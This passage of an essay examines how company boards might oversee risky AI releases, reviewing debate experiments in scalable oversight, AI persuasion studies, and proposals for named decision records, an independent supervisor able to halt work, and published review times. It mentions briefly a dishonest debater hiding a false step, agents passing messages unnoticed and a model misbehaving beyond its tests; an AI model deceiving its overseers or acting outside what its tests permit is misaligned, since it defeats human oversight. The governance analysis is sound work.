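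These are early results, and other studies are less favourable. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of written argument did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges on a much wider range of tasks. Debate did better than consultancy throughout. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not seen. That second comparison gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see everything but was less capable than the debaters.

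Researchers have since tried harder cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19, about which many already had firm beliefs. Participants judged more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing one. Engels and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They modelled oversight as a set of games and estimated that the overseer would win a debate game less than 52% of the time against a system 400 rating points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage can expect to score about ten points out of eleven.

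A debater can make a false argument too long to check by breaking it into a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong. His opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) presents a form of debate designed to prevent this. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can succeed without much more computation than a dishonest opponent. The result is mathematical, and boards can't use it yet.

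In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The study measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, not whether they ended up closer to the truth. Together with the results on consultancy, it suggests that directors should be wary of an AI-written case for release that nobody has been asked to oppose.

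### From short stories to a release vote

If debate worked as well in a boardroom as in these experiments, it would be very useful. Suppose again that 95% of proposed releases are sound and that the board needs to be 99% sure of one before approving it. A lay board that judged both sound and faulty proposals correctly 84% of the time, as in the debates of Michael and colleagues, would be just over 99% sure of the proposals it judged sound, and could approve them. With the 74% accuracy of the consultancies, it would be only about 98% sure and should refuse. Even with debate, the board would reject 16% of the sound proposals, at least until the staff came back with more evidence.

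This comparison is optimistic for several reasons. Each story contained the answer, but the results of an AI company's tests may not show whether its model is safe. Judges could trust that the quotations they saw were genuine, but when two engineers quote test results at each other, a director often can't tell whether either result means what they say. The researchers also made sure that somebody always argued for the right answer. In a company where everybody wants the release, nobody may volunteer to argue against it, and an employee told to do so may not try very hard.

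The most important difference is that most of the judges in the story experiments lacked information rather than skill. They could have answered the questions if they had been allowed to read the stories, whereas a lay director would often understand no more after reading every test result. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results on mathematics and programming suggest that debate may be much better at closing an information gap than an expertise gap.

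The Horizon trial was closer to a board's situation and went well, but it was one case, and the court had powers that no board has. A board could still pay an outside specialist to argue against a release, using the same data as the staff. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving experienced directors old technical proposals whose outcomes are known, with and without an opposing expert. The results would be more useful to boards than those of another experiment with short stories.

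### A name, a stop and two clocks

Auditors, evaluators and debaters can advise a board, but none of them can stop the work. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) consider this the main gap and propose three measures. In October they could find no AI laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop its work.

The company would name the person responsible for every important decision. Before acting, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and how the company answered. The public would see a summary with the responsible person's name. The evidence and the challengers' names would stay with an independent supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The records would cover releases and earlier decisions, such as which incidents to class as minor. If OpenAI had kept such a record in May, somebody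 there might have had to explain why agents passing messages to one another did not matter.

The supervisor would be a team inside the laboratory with an employee's access and the power to halt certain actions, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The team would take a concern to a senior manager, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. Participating laboratories would all pay into a common fund so that no company paid its own supervisor. The person who could order a stop would not report to the chief executive.

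Rosenbacke and colleagues model this on banking, where supervisors' powers range from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence. They acknowledge that formal powers are not enough. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A company should therefore test a stop with independent observers present, or admit that nobody has ever used or tested one.

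The third measure is to publish how long the company took to build each generation of models and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a company releases a model every 110 days and a single team needs 150 days to review each one. The first review will end 150 days after its model's release, and the fourth will end 270 days after its model's release, when the company has released two newer models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog review debt. They want the company to state in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step, though they don't claim that checking must always be faster than building.

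A company could publish the names, the records and the two times next week without anyone's permission. The supervisor's power to stop work would need a contract, and eventually a law, because a company could withdraw from a contract just when a stop became expensive. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them an interest in the idea. They also accept that nobody has shown that the measures would work for AI.

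### What a signature proves

A record can show who approved a release and whether anybody objected, but not whether the approver understood the decision. This is a serious problem for a board that knows less than its technical staff, because directors could sign complete records of decisions that none of them could have explained.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede part of this. They say a record alone provides answerability, the duty to explain a decision, but accountability also requires possible consequences. They call their second clock "time to check, not time to understand" because a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

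A person whose name is on a decision may make more effort to understand it, but effort does little to close an expertise asymmetry. A director who lacks the skill can more safely collect signatures from specialists before adding her own. Delaware law already protects directors who rely on experts in good faith. A public record could make this deference more attractive, and the file would then show many people relying on one another without showing that anybody had checked the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise the general danger that people with too much personal exposure will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

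The record could be more useful if the person responsible for the decision had to write down, before seeing the test results, what would make her refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar, that a claim of safety should come with a statement of what would show it to be wrong. If a director writes that she would refuse a model that attacked outside systems in even one of 1,000 simulated tasks, an auditor can later compare the results with her rule. If she can't write such a rule without asking the staff for it, she learns before the vote how much she depends on them.

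This would still not catch a danger that nobody had thought to list, such as the new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests of Astra missed. The supervisor would be more likely to notice it, because she could look beyond the agreed tests and would understand what she found. The objection about signatures is therefore weakest against a supervisor with the power to stop the work, which is also the measure a company can't introduce alone. The directors would still be trusting an expert whose work they couldn't check, but she would not owe her job to the people who wanted the release, and she could act without first persuading the board.
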